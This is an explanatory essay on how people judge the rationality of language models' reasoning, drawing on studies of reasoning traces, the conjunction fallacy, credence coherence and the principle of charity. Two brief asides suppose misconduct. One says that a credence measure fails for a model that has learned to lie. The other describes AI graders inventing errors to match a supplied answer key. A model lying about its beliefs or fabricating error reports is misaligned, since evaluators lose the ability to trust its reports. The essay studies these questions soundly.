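# Judging the rationality of AI reasoning by human standards

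## What it means to judge a piece of reasoning

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Many current models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. For a physics problem, the trace may include some equations, an abandoned approach, a second approach and a final number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such "reasoning" systems as mainstream since early 2025 and much better than their predecessors at hard mathematics, coding and science.

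People read these traces, or at least the answers, and judge whether the reasoning is sound. An evaluator, as the term is used here, is anyone who makes this judgment, such as a teacher, a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis, or a researcher scoring a new model. Evaluators apply human rules of good reasoning with human faculties, and either may be faulty. A bad mark can therefore come from a fault in the model or in the marking, and we can't tell which from the mark alone.

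### Three questions about one text

"Was that good reasoning?" can mean at least three things. Is the conclusion true? Does the written argument support it? Is the process that produced the text reliable, meaning that it would also do well on similar problems? Evaluators often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) judged the correctness of answers separately from the quality of the arguments for them. They labelled the final answer and the first false step in 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to 79 hard physics questions. In 130 solutions the answer was right and the steps contained no error, and in 83 the answer was wrong. The remaining 24 reached the right answer despite a false step, but most of those steps were harmless: eight were in lines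 of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the requested answer. Only two solutions had a real gap in the argument. One correctly concluded that a mute on a violin's bridge lowers a certain resonance frequency, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude falls. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

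On questions like these, a right answer from a strong model is fairly good evidence of a sound argument, but the link can be much weaker. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, for small models trained on grade-school mathematics, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as the problems got harder. The researchers also trained some models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, although the steps they wrote were for a different problem and gave no support to their answers.

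An error in a reasoning trace doesn't always make the conclusion wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which earlier steps each step of a trace relies on, and by that method 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. An evaluator who rejects a whole trace at the first false step will therefore reject many arguments that hold. Good reasoning can also lead to a wrong conclusion, as when a doctor follows the best statistics and still loses a patient. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, point out that some good inductive arguments (arguments from observed cases to unobserved ones) have true premises and a false conclusion.

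The reliability of the process is the hardest of the three to judge from a single text. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give the example of a test question that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. A model that has met the definition can recall "appeal to ignorance" without working anything out, and a person who has never met the term could not work it out at all. A right answer here says little about how the model would handle an unfamiliar argument. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to look at the steps as well, and they call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. (Whether the trace shows how the model really reached its answer is a separate matter.)

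Even a valid trace doesn't show that a system reasons reliably, because it is only one case. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) borrow a distinction from developmental and comparative psychology between competence, which is what a system knows and can do, and performance, which is what it does on a given test. A system may perform poorly because the test is unsuitable. They also note that assessments mostly look at results, since behaviour is easier to observe than reasoning.

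There is good evidence that people judge reasoning partly by its result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the man decides to go ahead, and in another his physician decides. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all of them rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the decision and the information behind it were the same. Even the 44 participants who said that the outcome should not count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though the size of that gap is uncertain because the group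 was so small.

AI systems that grade other systems' work can also judge an argument by its conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of them a solution and an answer described as known to be correct, then changed only that answer. When the supplied answer matched a solution's own wrong conclusion, the AI judges reported errors 66 percentage points less often than they did with the true answer. When a false answer contradicted a sound solution, they reported errors 58 percentage points more often, and in 83% of the new reports they placed the supposed mistake in an intermediate step. As Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge, this is not plainly irrational, because a trustworthy answer key is evidence about whether a solution contains an error. But a judge that works this way presents a check of the conclusion as an assessment of the argument.

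Judges also agree far more about answers than about reasons. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had native speakers of eleven languages and an AI judge mark 179 solutions to mathematics problems. Beesetty measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.93 on whether the answer was correct, but 0.09 on whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Most of that gap came from the instructions. When Beesetty gave the AI judge the same wording as the people, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two human groups. So people can agree fairly well about what went wrong in an argument, provided they are first told precisely what to look for.

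### Norms, bias and fair judgement

A norm of rationality is a rule for how one ought to reason. The laws of logic and probability are the usual examples. Anyone who calls a piece of reasoning bad is relying on such a norm, even if they can't state it.

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness. He contrasts it with the errors of a merely incompetent basketball referee, who calls the same collision sometimes against the attacker and sometimes against the defender, at random and for both teams. One reviewer of the book objects that the definition is too broad, because someone who always makes the same mistake in logic reasons badly but would not ordinarily be called biased. That seems right about ordinary speech, but the broader definition is still more useful for judging reasoning, because systematic errors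 go in the same direction each time and do not average out as the evaluator marks more answers.

To show that an evaluator has made a mistake, we must compare the verdict with the ground truth, which is the correct answer, established independently of the evaluator's opinion. The answer key can differ from the ground truth. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard questions, and judged the official answer to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective. Another question, on metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose one million would lose the mark even if its reasoning was sound.

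A fair judgement of a piece of reasoning treats like cases alike, a requirement Kelly discusses under the name of symmetry. The same argument should get the same verdict whoever wrote it and whether or not the evaluator likes its conclusion. Symmetry is necessary but not sufficient, because an evaluator can apply a bad rule consistently to everyone. A fair judgement also requires a norm that is correct for the case, applied to what was actually written.

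An evaluator can give false credit, by accepting unsound reasoning, or false blame, by rejecting sound reasoning. These errors call for different remedies, and the evaluator's overall accuracy doesn't show which one is occurring.

### A worked example

Suppose that 664 patients receive a treatment and 328 do not, with these results:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 | 664 |
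| Untreated | 287 | 41 | 328 |

The four counts come from Stich and Nisbett. Do they give any sign that the treatment works? The relevant norm is to compare the rate of recovery with the treatment to the rate without it. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, write the difference as Δp, the probability of the outcome when the supposed cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent:

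Δp = 581/664 − 287/328 = 0.875 − 0.875 = 0

Both rates are exactly 87.5%, so the table offers no evidence that the treatment helps. (It does not prove the treatment useless. If the treated patients had been sicker to begin with, an equal rate could hide a benefit. The question was only what these numbers show.)

Many people still see an effect in data like these. According to Stich and Nisbett, they point to the largest number and say that "many people who got the treatment were cured, so the treatment is effective." Slightly more careful subjects also look at the 83 and note that most treated patients recovered. Neither group uses the bottom row. When asked for the principle behind the inference, they are prepared to endorse one that the table shows to be false: if A is often followed by B, then B is more likely with A than without it.

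Tables like this one are also the kind that mislead people most. Matute and colleagues report that the illusion is stronger when either the outcome or the supposed cause is common, and strongest when both are, because the two then often coincide. Here 87.5% of the patients recovered and 67% had the treatment. Matute and colleagues also say that people often judge causes fairly well by intuition, and that those who go wrong under these conditions are no less intelligent than others.

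Suppose an evaluator who reasons from the largest number grades two models. One calculates both recovery rates, finds them equal and concludes that the data show no sign of an effect. The other concludes that the treatment works because a large majority of treated patients recovered (581 of 664).

| | Model that compares the rates | Model that counts recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who compares the rates | Accepts | Rejects |
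| Evaluator who counts recoveries | Rejects (false blame) | Accepts (false credit) |

The evaluator in the bottom row ranks the worse model above the better one, and nothing in the experience of marking would reveal this to her. The second model's answer reads like common sense to her, while the first model seems to have missed the obvious fact that hundreds of people got better. She may be even-handed, marking a student or a colleague in the same way. The second model's mistake is a shared error, meaning one that the evaluator would also make and so does not recognize. A larger test might not expose her error either. On tables where the treatment really does help, both models say that it helps and she agrees with both, so her marks look reasonable over much of the test and go wrong only where the two models' rules give different answers.

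The example also shows that the three questions can have different answers. If a later trial showed that the treatment works, the second model's conclusion would be true, but its argument from this table would be as bad as before. A model that answers "no effect" to every such question would be right here, but its process would be unreliable. We could discover this only by testing it on a table that shows a real difference.

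Real models have rated an ineffective treatment as effective. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three 2024 models 1,000 lists of patients in which the treatment made no difference to recovery, and asked them to rate its effect from 0 (none) to 100. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0 and averaged about 76. Claude-3.5-Sonnet answered 0 in 4.6% of cases and Gemini-1.5-Pro in 20.5%. Carro and colleagues caution that the models may have been avoiding the ends of the scale, and they did not prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The models are also long out of date, so the result doesn't show what a current one would do. Still, an evaluator who counts recoveries could have found models that agreed with her.

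### The parts of a judgement

The evaluator marked those two answers correctly, but a fault in her standard, her assumptions, her own thinking or her community's habits could have led her to the wrong verdict. Few people would dispute the comparison of rates once they have seen it, but other norms are disputed, and norms devised for people may not hold for a machine. To apply a standard, the evaluator must also make many assumptions, for instance that the model understood "does it work?" as she did. She may notice a habit in a model that she overlooks in her own thinking. She learned the habit from her community, and if her colleagues count recoveries too, none of them will correct her. Stich and Nisbett used cases of this kind to argue that people's acceptance of a rule does not justify it.

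A model that has learned from people's writing may repeat their reasoning mistakes, and which of those mistakes people can see depends on how far human and machine errors overlap. The evaluator also reads only what the model wrote, which may be a poor guide to how it reached its conclusion. Her judgment may be influenced by the author's name, the polish of the style, and the opinion she often already holds on the subject. Some checks, however, don't depend on her own standard of reasoning. For the treatment table, she can divide 581 by 664 and 287 by 328 without first giving up her view of the treatment.

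## Which standards of rationality people use, and whether they apply to a machine

An evaluator who compares two recovery rates uses probability theory as her standard. Most research on human reasoning errors also uses the rules of logic. The philosopher Edward Stein calls this view the Standard Picture, on which rational people reason by principles "based on rules of logic, probability theory and so forth" (quoted in Rysiew, *Rationality Disputes*, 2008). Other theorists judge reasoning by how well it suits its environment, how well it uses limited time, or how often it leads to the truth. These standards often lead to the same judgment, but they lead to different judgments of people's answers to a well-known question about a bank teller.

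### The main standards

An evaluator can use logic and probability to find a fault in reasoning without knowing the truth. Nobody can look up the correct probability of rain on a given street tomorrow, and two people with different information may reasonably give different figures. But if one person puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, she has to change at least one figure, because the two must add up to 100%.

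Critics doubt that these rules amount to a theory of good reasoning. Logic describes which statements follow from which, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman stressed that nothing about what to believe follows immediately from this. If someone notices that her beliefs imply an absurd conclusion, logic permits her to accept the conclusion or give up one of the beliefs. Kornblith's *What Does Logic Have to Do with Justified Belief?* challenges the common view that a justified belief rests on a good argument that one could write down. He regards this view as a substantive empirical claim about how minds form beliefs, and he denies that the laws of logic have authority over belief merely because they are laws of logic.

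Nobody can follow the rules completely, either. Rysiew repeats a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak that a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, would need about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows to check whether 138 beliefs are consistent. Other methods are much faster in many cases, but no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty lies in the problem itself, so neither a human nor a computer could meet a standard that demands full consistency.

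The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators prefer to judge a method of reasoning by whether it gives accurate results in the environment where people use it. One of their examples is the recognition heuristic, which is to choose the option you recognize when you recognize only one of two. It works well for choosing food because people have mostly learned to recognize things that are safe to eat, even though it ignores nearly all the evidence and resembles no law of logic. Rysiew points out two problems with this standard. A habit that suited prehistoric conditions may fail in modern ones, and a person may reach a true belief by a rule that ignores so much evidence that we hesitate to call the belief rational.

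Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice must allow for limits on what people can know and compute. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths made this idea more precise by defining the best method as the one with the greatest expected benefit after the time and computation it uses are counted against it. A similar idea in AI is Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) describes as perfect rationality adjusted for limited computing resources. By this standard, a rough rule that is right for a doctor with thirty seconds to decide can be wrong for one with a week. Likewise, a model reasons badly if it writes ten pages to add two small numbers, even if it gets the correct sum.

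In *Strategic Reliabilism*, Bishop and Trout (2008) evaluate methods of reasoning by how often they give correct answers. Suppose Susan must predict which applicants will succeed in graduate school, and she relies mostly on letters of recommendation. Her method's score is the share of correct predictions it makes on a representative set of applicants. If a colleague weighs the same evidence differently, the method with the higher score is, other things equal, the better way to reason. The set must resemble the problems Susan can expect to face, because a high score on unusual cases is of little use to her.

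Bishop and Trout also want a method to be reliable across the kinds of problem within its range. Human colour vision, for example, is generally reliable but less so in artificial light. We can tell beforehand when the light is artificial, so we can decide not to trust our colour judgements there. That makes the method more reliable but narrower, and too many such exceptions would make it hard to use. Bishop and Trout also count the time a method takes against it, and they give more credit for truths about significant matters than for truths about trivial ones.

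The philosopher Ram Neta objects that a theory of knowledge should consider only reliability, not significance. Bishop and Trout reply with the example of a man who reasons very reliably about the distance between his shoelaces while he falls down stairs and forgets to eat. They credit Jonathan Weinberg with a more practical objection, that nobody can carry out the necessary cost-benefit calculation for most of what people think about. They accept that precise scoring works only in restricted domains, and they name comparing computer models as one. Language models are easier to score than people because a researcher can give each model the same ten thousand questions. But millions of people use the same model for different purposes, so it's hard to say which questions would be representative.

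### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked the students whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second option.

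In probability theory this answer can't be right. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term cannot be negative. If 20 of 1,000 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, then at most 20 are feminist bank tellers. Psychologists call a violation of this rule in a direct comparison the conjunction fallacy.

Training did little to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman also placed the two statements in a list of eight and asked people to rank them all. Among doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory, 85% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Physicians made the corresponding mistake about patients' symptoms 91% of the time. In a simpler version, where people rated the probability of each statement, the error rate among graduate students with several statistics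 courses fell to 36%. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make the error because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, reply that many of these people were answering a different question. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible, credible or reasonable given the evidence. Listeners also assume that a speaker tells them things for a purpose. The description of Linda would be irrelevant to a question about mathematical probability, since the conjunction rule holds whatever she is like. So a cooperative listener looks for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant, and under that meaning the feminist bank teller may well be the better answer.

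To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to solve the problem and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Fifteen students had broken the rule, and 12 of those gave no mathematical explanation. The students explained the word after answering, so some may have chosen explanations that fit their answers. In another experiment, students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, so they had a use for the description before they were asked about probability. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none broke the rule.

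These results show that wording matters a great deal, but ambiguity can't account for all the errors. Tversky and Kahneman had already removed the word "probability" from some of their tests. In one, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, so the longer one can never be the better bet. Yet 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer one, presumably because its mix of colours looks more like the die.

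Later experiments point the same way. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, found the error as often when people placed bets as when they judged "probability". Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, discouraged people from reading "p" as "p and not q", and still saw frequent violations in bets. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered study with 1,032 participants, repeated an experiment that Hertwig and Kahneman had worked on together to settle their disagreement. Neither asking for frequencies nor clarifying the wording removed the effect, though the second character, a man named James, produced no effect to begin with. On balance, some people misread the question and others make a real mistake about chance, and an evaluator can't tell which from the answer alone.

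Suppose a student picks the feminist bank teller. By the Standard Picture, she has made an error if she took "probable" in the mathematical sense, but the conjunction rule doesn't apply to her answer if she took it to mean "plausible". Gigerenzer would credit her with working out what the questioner probably wanted, a habit that serves her well in nearly every other conversation.

Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students a one-sentence argument for each answer, which left them nothing to calculate, and 65% still found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the valid one. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for the mistake. A defender of Simon's approach could still point out that resemblance is a quick guide and often a good one, since common things usually look typical.

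Bishop and Trout's theory evaluates the student's method rather than her single answer, and relying on resemblance might work well on the problems she usually meets. The theory does suggest that she should stop relying on it when one option includes the other, since she can recognize such questions in advance, just as she can recognize artificial light.

### From human reasoning to a norm for machines

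A machine's answers to similar questions can depend on which version of the task it is given. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked an AI decision model called Jev whether a person was more likely to hold a certain job, or to hold that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly 500 times out of 500 in the original wording, known as the Linda problem, and wrongly 500 times out of 500 in an edited version. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. The original problem appears in many books and articles, so familiarity may explain the perfect score. An evaluator who used only one version would have reached the opposite conclusion about Jev from an evaluator who used only the other.

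The excuses available to the student apply less well to a model. A model did not evolve where food was scarce, and its limits of time and memory differ from ours. But it learned the word "probable" from people, so it may well have picked up the everyday meanings along with the mathematical one.

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that AI researchers who wanted machines to reason as people do took a description of human reasoning and made it the norm. A machine that departs from the description then counts as a failure, although nobody has shown that people ought to reason that way. Taken literally, this norm would require a machine to choose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem, because most people do.

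The argument doesn't fit all of AI. Russell's definitions of rationality concern maximizing expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best average result by some measure of success. That measure need not refer to human thinking. The paper rejects such definitions, arguing that they leave no difference between acting rationally and acting ethically. This is unconvincing, since a chess program maximizes its chance of winning, but that doesn't make its moves ethical. The paper also concedes that much AI work, such as machine translation, does not try to imitate human reasoning.

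Researchers have tested models with measures of rationality designed for people. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) used established rationality questionnaires from several fields and rated the models highly, especially the larger ones. It also rated their "collective rationality" very high, partly because they were more inclined to cooperate than people are. Whether cooperation is rational depends on the standard used. If each player in a game does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, standard game theory recommends refusing.

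### Whether a language model can be irrational

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a language model that contradicts itself is irrational or arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms of rationality apply to her and she breaks them. Those norms don't apply to something arational, such as a toaster, so it would be odd to blame it for having no consistent beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues concentrate on coherence norms, which concern how beliefs should agree with one another, and grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world.

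Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on what a belief is for. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas imagining something false isn't a mistake. A model that has had only its initial training, or pre-training, has the task of predicting how text continues. An internal state that helps with this does its job even if it represents the world wrongly, so they conclude that it isn't a belief. The text that such a model learns from is also full of contradictions, so requiring the model to be coherent would conflict with the task of learning that text.

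Developers usually train a model further, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the answers they prefer. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if this training rewards truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire truth as an aim, so they can count as beliefs and coherence norms apply to them. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that someone selected because it was true, might have the same effect. Training it on text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because the argument concerns what the states are supposed to do.

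Probability also requires a measure of how strongly the model believes something, which philosophers call a credence. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens (words or pieces of words) and not to claims about the world. Hofweber and colleagues get from one to the other by asking "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and call the sum as(p). The sum for replies that disagree is ds(p). The credence is then

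cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose p is "Linda is a bank teller", and a model gives a total probability of 0.09 to replies that agree, 0.81 to replies that disagree and 0.10 to evasive replies. The formula leaves out the evasive replies, so the model's credence in p is 0.09/0.90 = 0.10. If the same method gives a credence of 0.30 for "Linda is a feminist bank teller", the model has broken the conjunction rule.

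Why should that matter to a system that aims at truth? Hofweber and colleagues use a result by the philosopher James Joyce. Score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the scores. Lower is better. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and score better however the world turns out. In the invented case, setting both credences to 0.20 is enough:

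| What is true of Linda | Score with 0.10 and 0.30 | Score with 0.20 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist bank teller | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Bank teller, not a feminist | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Not a bank teller | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The model can work out, without any information about Linda's job, that its original credences are less accurate than they could be. This is a strong argument for the conjunction rule, and it applies to any person or machine that aims at accurate credences.

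The account is weakest on that condition. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so the training may aim at agreement with people instead of truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this but note that philosophers raise similar doubts about whether human perception connects us with the truth or only with appearances. The conflict between the two stages of training is harder to dismiss. A model may contradict itself because it failed to be coherent or because it successfully learned contradictory text. In related experiments on models trained with controlled data, the models' probabilities followed the amount of incoherence in the data. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the idea that rational norms have an effect, but a system that merely copied its data would show the same pattern.

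The formula measures what the model's answers reveal, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie. More generally, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that incoherent figures may come from incoherent beliefs or from a method that reports the beliefs badly. Asking a model for a number may work better than expected, since *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models.

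It is also unclear which of a model's answers have to be coherent with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that when questions came in separate conversations, models often broke the rules of probability, including the rule that a broader claim can't be less probable than a narrower one. Within a single dialogue the stronger models were mostly coherent, apparently because they could consult their earlier answers. A person who gave different answers on Monday and Tuesday would owe us an explanation, since she is the same person on both days. Two conversations with a model share the same trained network but have no memory of each other, unless a developer adds it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) similarly argues that if a model plays a weather forecaster in one set of questions and someone else in another, it isn't clear that the two roles' probabilities ought to match. It proposes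 testing coherence within one role at a time.

Exact coherence may be too much to ask. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little of it and treats coherence as a matter of degree. That seems the only workable way to apply the norm to anyone, since checking beliefs for consistency with a truth table can take 10⁴¹ rows.

Hofweber and colleagues don't apply norms for changing one's beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem, which gives the new probability of a claim after new evidence, because they could not see what would count as evidence for a model that doesn't perceive. This argument is weaker now that models read documents, search results and images during a conversation, since it's natural to call these evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models changed their credences more consistently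 with the theorem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, recent reasoning models applied it correctly on test problems, and their remaining errors were mostly numerical. Good performance removes one reason for thinking that it makes no sense to ask whether a norm of belief applies to models, though it doesn't prove that one does, since a calculator also gets its sums right.

### Where the choice of standard matters

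Some answers are wrong by all of these standards. If a model estimates that 20 of 1,000 women are bank tellers and 50 are feminist bank tellers, its figures cannot both be right. That is an error whether we judge by accuracy, as Gigerenzer does, or by the Standard Picture. Lack of time could excuse the model, but it would not make both figures true. The same goes for the claim that the treatment table shows a higher recovery rate among treated patients, and for a bet on the longer sequence of colours. In each case the question has a fixed meaning and the mistake can be shown by counting.

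The choice of standard matters once the evaluator is judging the reasoner rather than the answer. Whether a quick rule was sensible depends on the problems it usually meets and on the resources a better method would have required. A model that ignores most of the evidence but is usually right does well by Gigerenzer's standard and badly by one that requires it to weigh everything relevant. Anyone who calls a model irrational for contradicting itself across two conversations has to accept that it has beliefs, that they aim at truth, and that both conversations express the same ones.

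An evaluator can often avoid the dispute over whether a model is irrational or only arational. If a hospital asks a model about the same patient in two conversations and gets a 10% risk of a stroke in one and 30% in the other, the staff can't plan the patient's care on both figures. Either way, they need to find out which is closer to the truth.

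## What an evaluator must assume before calling an answer an error

The student who chose the feminist bank teller broke a rule of probability only if she took "probable" in its mathematical sense. Her answer alone doesn't show how she took it, so an evaluator who calls it an error must assume something about what she meant, and often about what she wanted and knew. Evaluating a language model requires the same kinds of assumptions, but those that work for people may not hold for the model.

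### The principle of charity

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour. If her translation has a speaker saying that it is both raining and not raining, either he believes a contradiction or she has mistaken the meaning of a word. Quine thought the mistake more likely. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, quote his remark that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation." The advice to avoid interpretations that make people seem absurd is called the principle of charity.

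Donald Davidson, another philosopher, turned this advice into a condition for understanding anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he faced the problem that we can't tell what a speaker's words mean without knowing what she believes, and vice versa. His solution is to assume that her beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true by our own standards. If she makes the same sound whenever a rabbit runs past, we guess that the sound is about rabbits and test the guess against what she says later. We may decide that she is wrong about a particular rabbit, but we have to start by assuming that she is right about most things.

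Davidson held that more than one interpretation will always fit a speaker's behaviour. He compared this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same day and neither is wrong. This is less reassuring for an evaluator, because an answer may be correct under one interpretation and an error under another.

Critics object that a strong principle of charity would make irrationality impossible to discover. Much of the argument concerns the selection task, which Ludwig describes in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. Four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. The correct answer is E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 5, although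 nothing behind the 5 could break it. Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that only 5 of 128 university students solved a similar problem with partly masked cards.

Stich thinks the other 123 students plainly understood the question, though a determined defender of charity could say they must have understood it differently. When the experimenters had students uncover a card they had left out, many agreed that it broke the rule and still insisted they had not needed to see it.

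Ludwig replies that we can recognize such a mistake only because nearly everything else the students do makes sense. He also offers an excuse for choosing the 5. If a card sharp says, "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace," we take him to mean that all the aces have the mark. Someone who reads the rule about vowels the same way has a good reason to turn over the 5. Ludwig adds that people understand their mistake once someone explains it. But some students had seen the counterexample and didn't change their minds, which is hard to reconcile with this claim.

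The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because someone can be reasonable about most things and still make an error that nearly everyone makes. Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of the principle of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. They favour a middle version, in which we should call people irrational only when evidence supports an account of what they are doing instead. For example, people predict extremely high grades for a student with a very good sense of humour, as they do for one with very high intelligence scores, though they don't believe humour and grades are closely related. They seem to match an extreme description with an extreme prediction, and experimenters can test whether they do the same with other questions.

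Stich proposes that when we attribute beliefs to others, we assume that they are similar to us, not that they are rational. We can describe someone as believing that only one card matters because we can imagine making that mistake. When we can't imagine making an error, we are unsure whether the person holds the mistaken belief at all. If he is right, evaluators will tend to treat a model's stranger errors as malfunctions and its more familiar ones as mistaken beliefs, even if the same process produced both.

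### One set of answers, four explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observation can settle both what an agent wants and how well it reasons without some assumption of charity. The paper is about programs that learn what people want by watching what they do, but its argument applies to any agent, including a model.

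They describe an agent by two things. Its reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation and so represents what the agent wants. Its planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all of the agent's good sense and all of its biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that would produce it:

p(R) = π

Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any goal what p would do with the reverse of that goal. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). If this planner has the reversed goal, the two reversals cancel:

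(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A chess player who wants to win and plays perfectly makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. Watching more games won't help an observer tell them apart, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Suppose that a model answers three questions, the first two correctly and the third incorrectly. Let R give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. At least four explanations fit:

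| What the model wants | How it chooses | Which answers fail by its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (R) | Picks the higher-scoring answer, except on questions like the third | The third |
| Incorrect answers (−R) | Picks the lower-scoring answer, except on questions like the third | The first two |
| Exactly the answers it gave | Always picks the higher-scoring answer | None |
| Nothing | Gives these answers whatever the goal | None, as it has no goal |

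An evaluator who calls the model's incorrect third answer an error, as most people would, assumes that the model's goal is to answer correctly. If its goal is to answer incorrectly, its errors are the two correct answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the right goal and planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and their argument covers any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so wanting to be wrong is about as simple an explanation as wanting to be right. The explanations in the last two rows may be simpler still, since they need only a record of the behaviour and a short instruction.

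A realistic account of someone's biases, by contrast, is very detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, but the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture.

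They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. In the example, assuming that the model aims at correct answers is enough to rule out the other three rows and make the third answer a mistake. The evaluator has some grounds for this assumption, since she asked for correct answers and the developer probably rewarded them. But this reasoning itself assumes that models acquire the goals that training rewards.

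The evaluator could instead assume that the model reasons perfectly. She would then have to conclude that every answer matched the model's preferences exactly, so no answer could count as an error. The strongest principle of charity would also prevent her from calling any answer an error.

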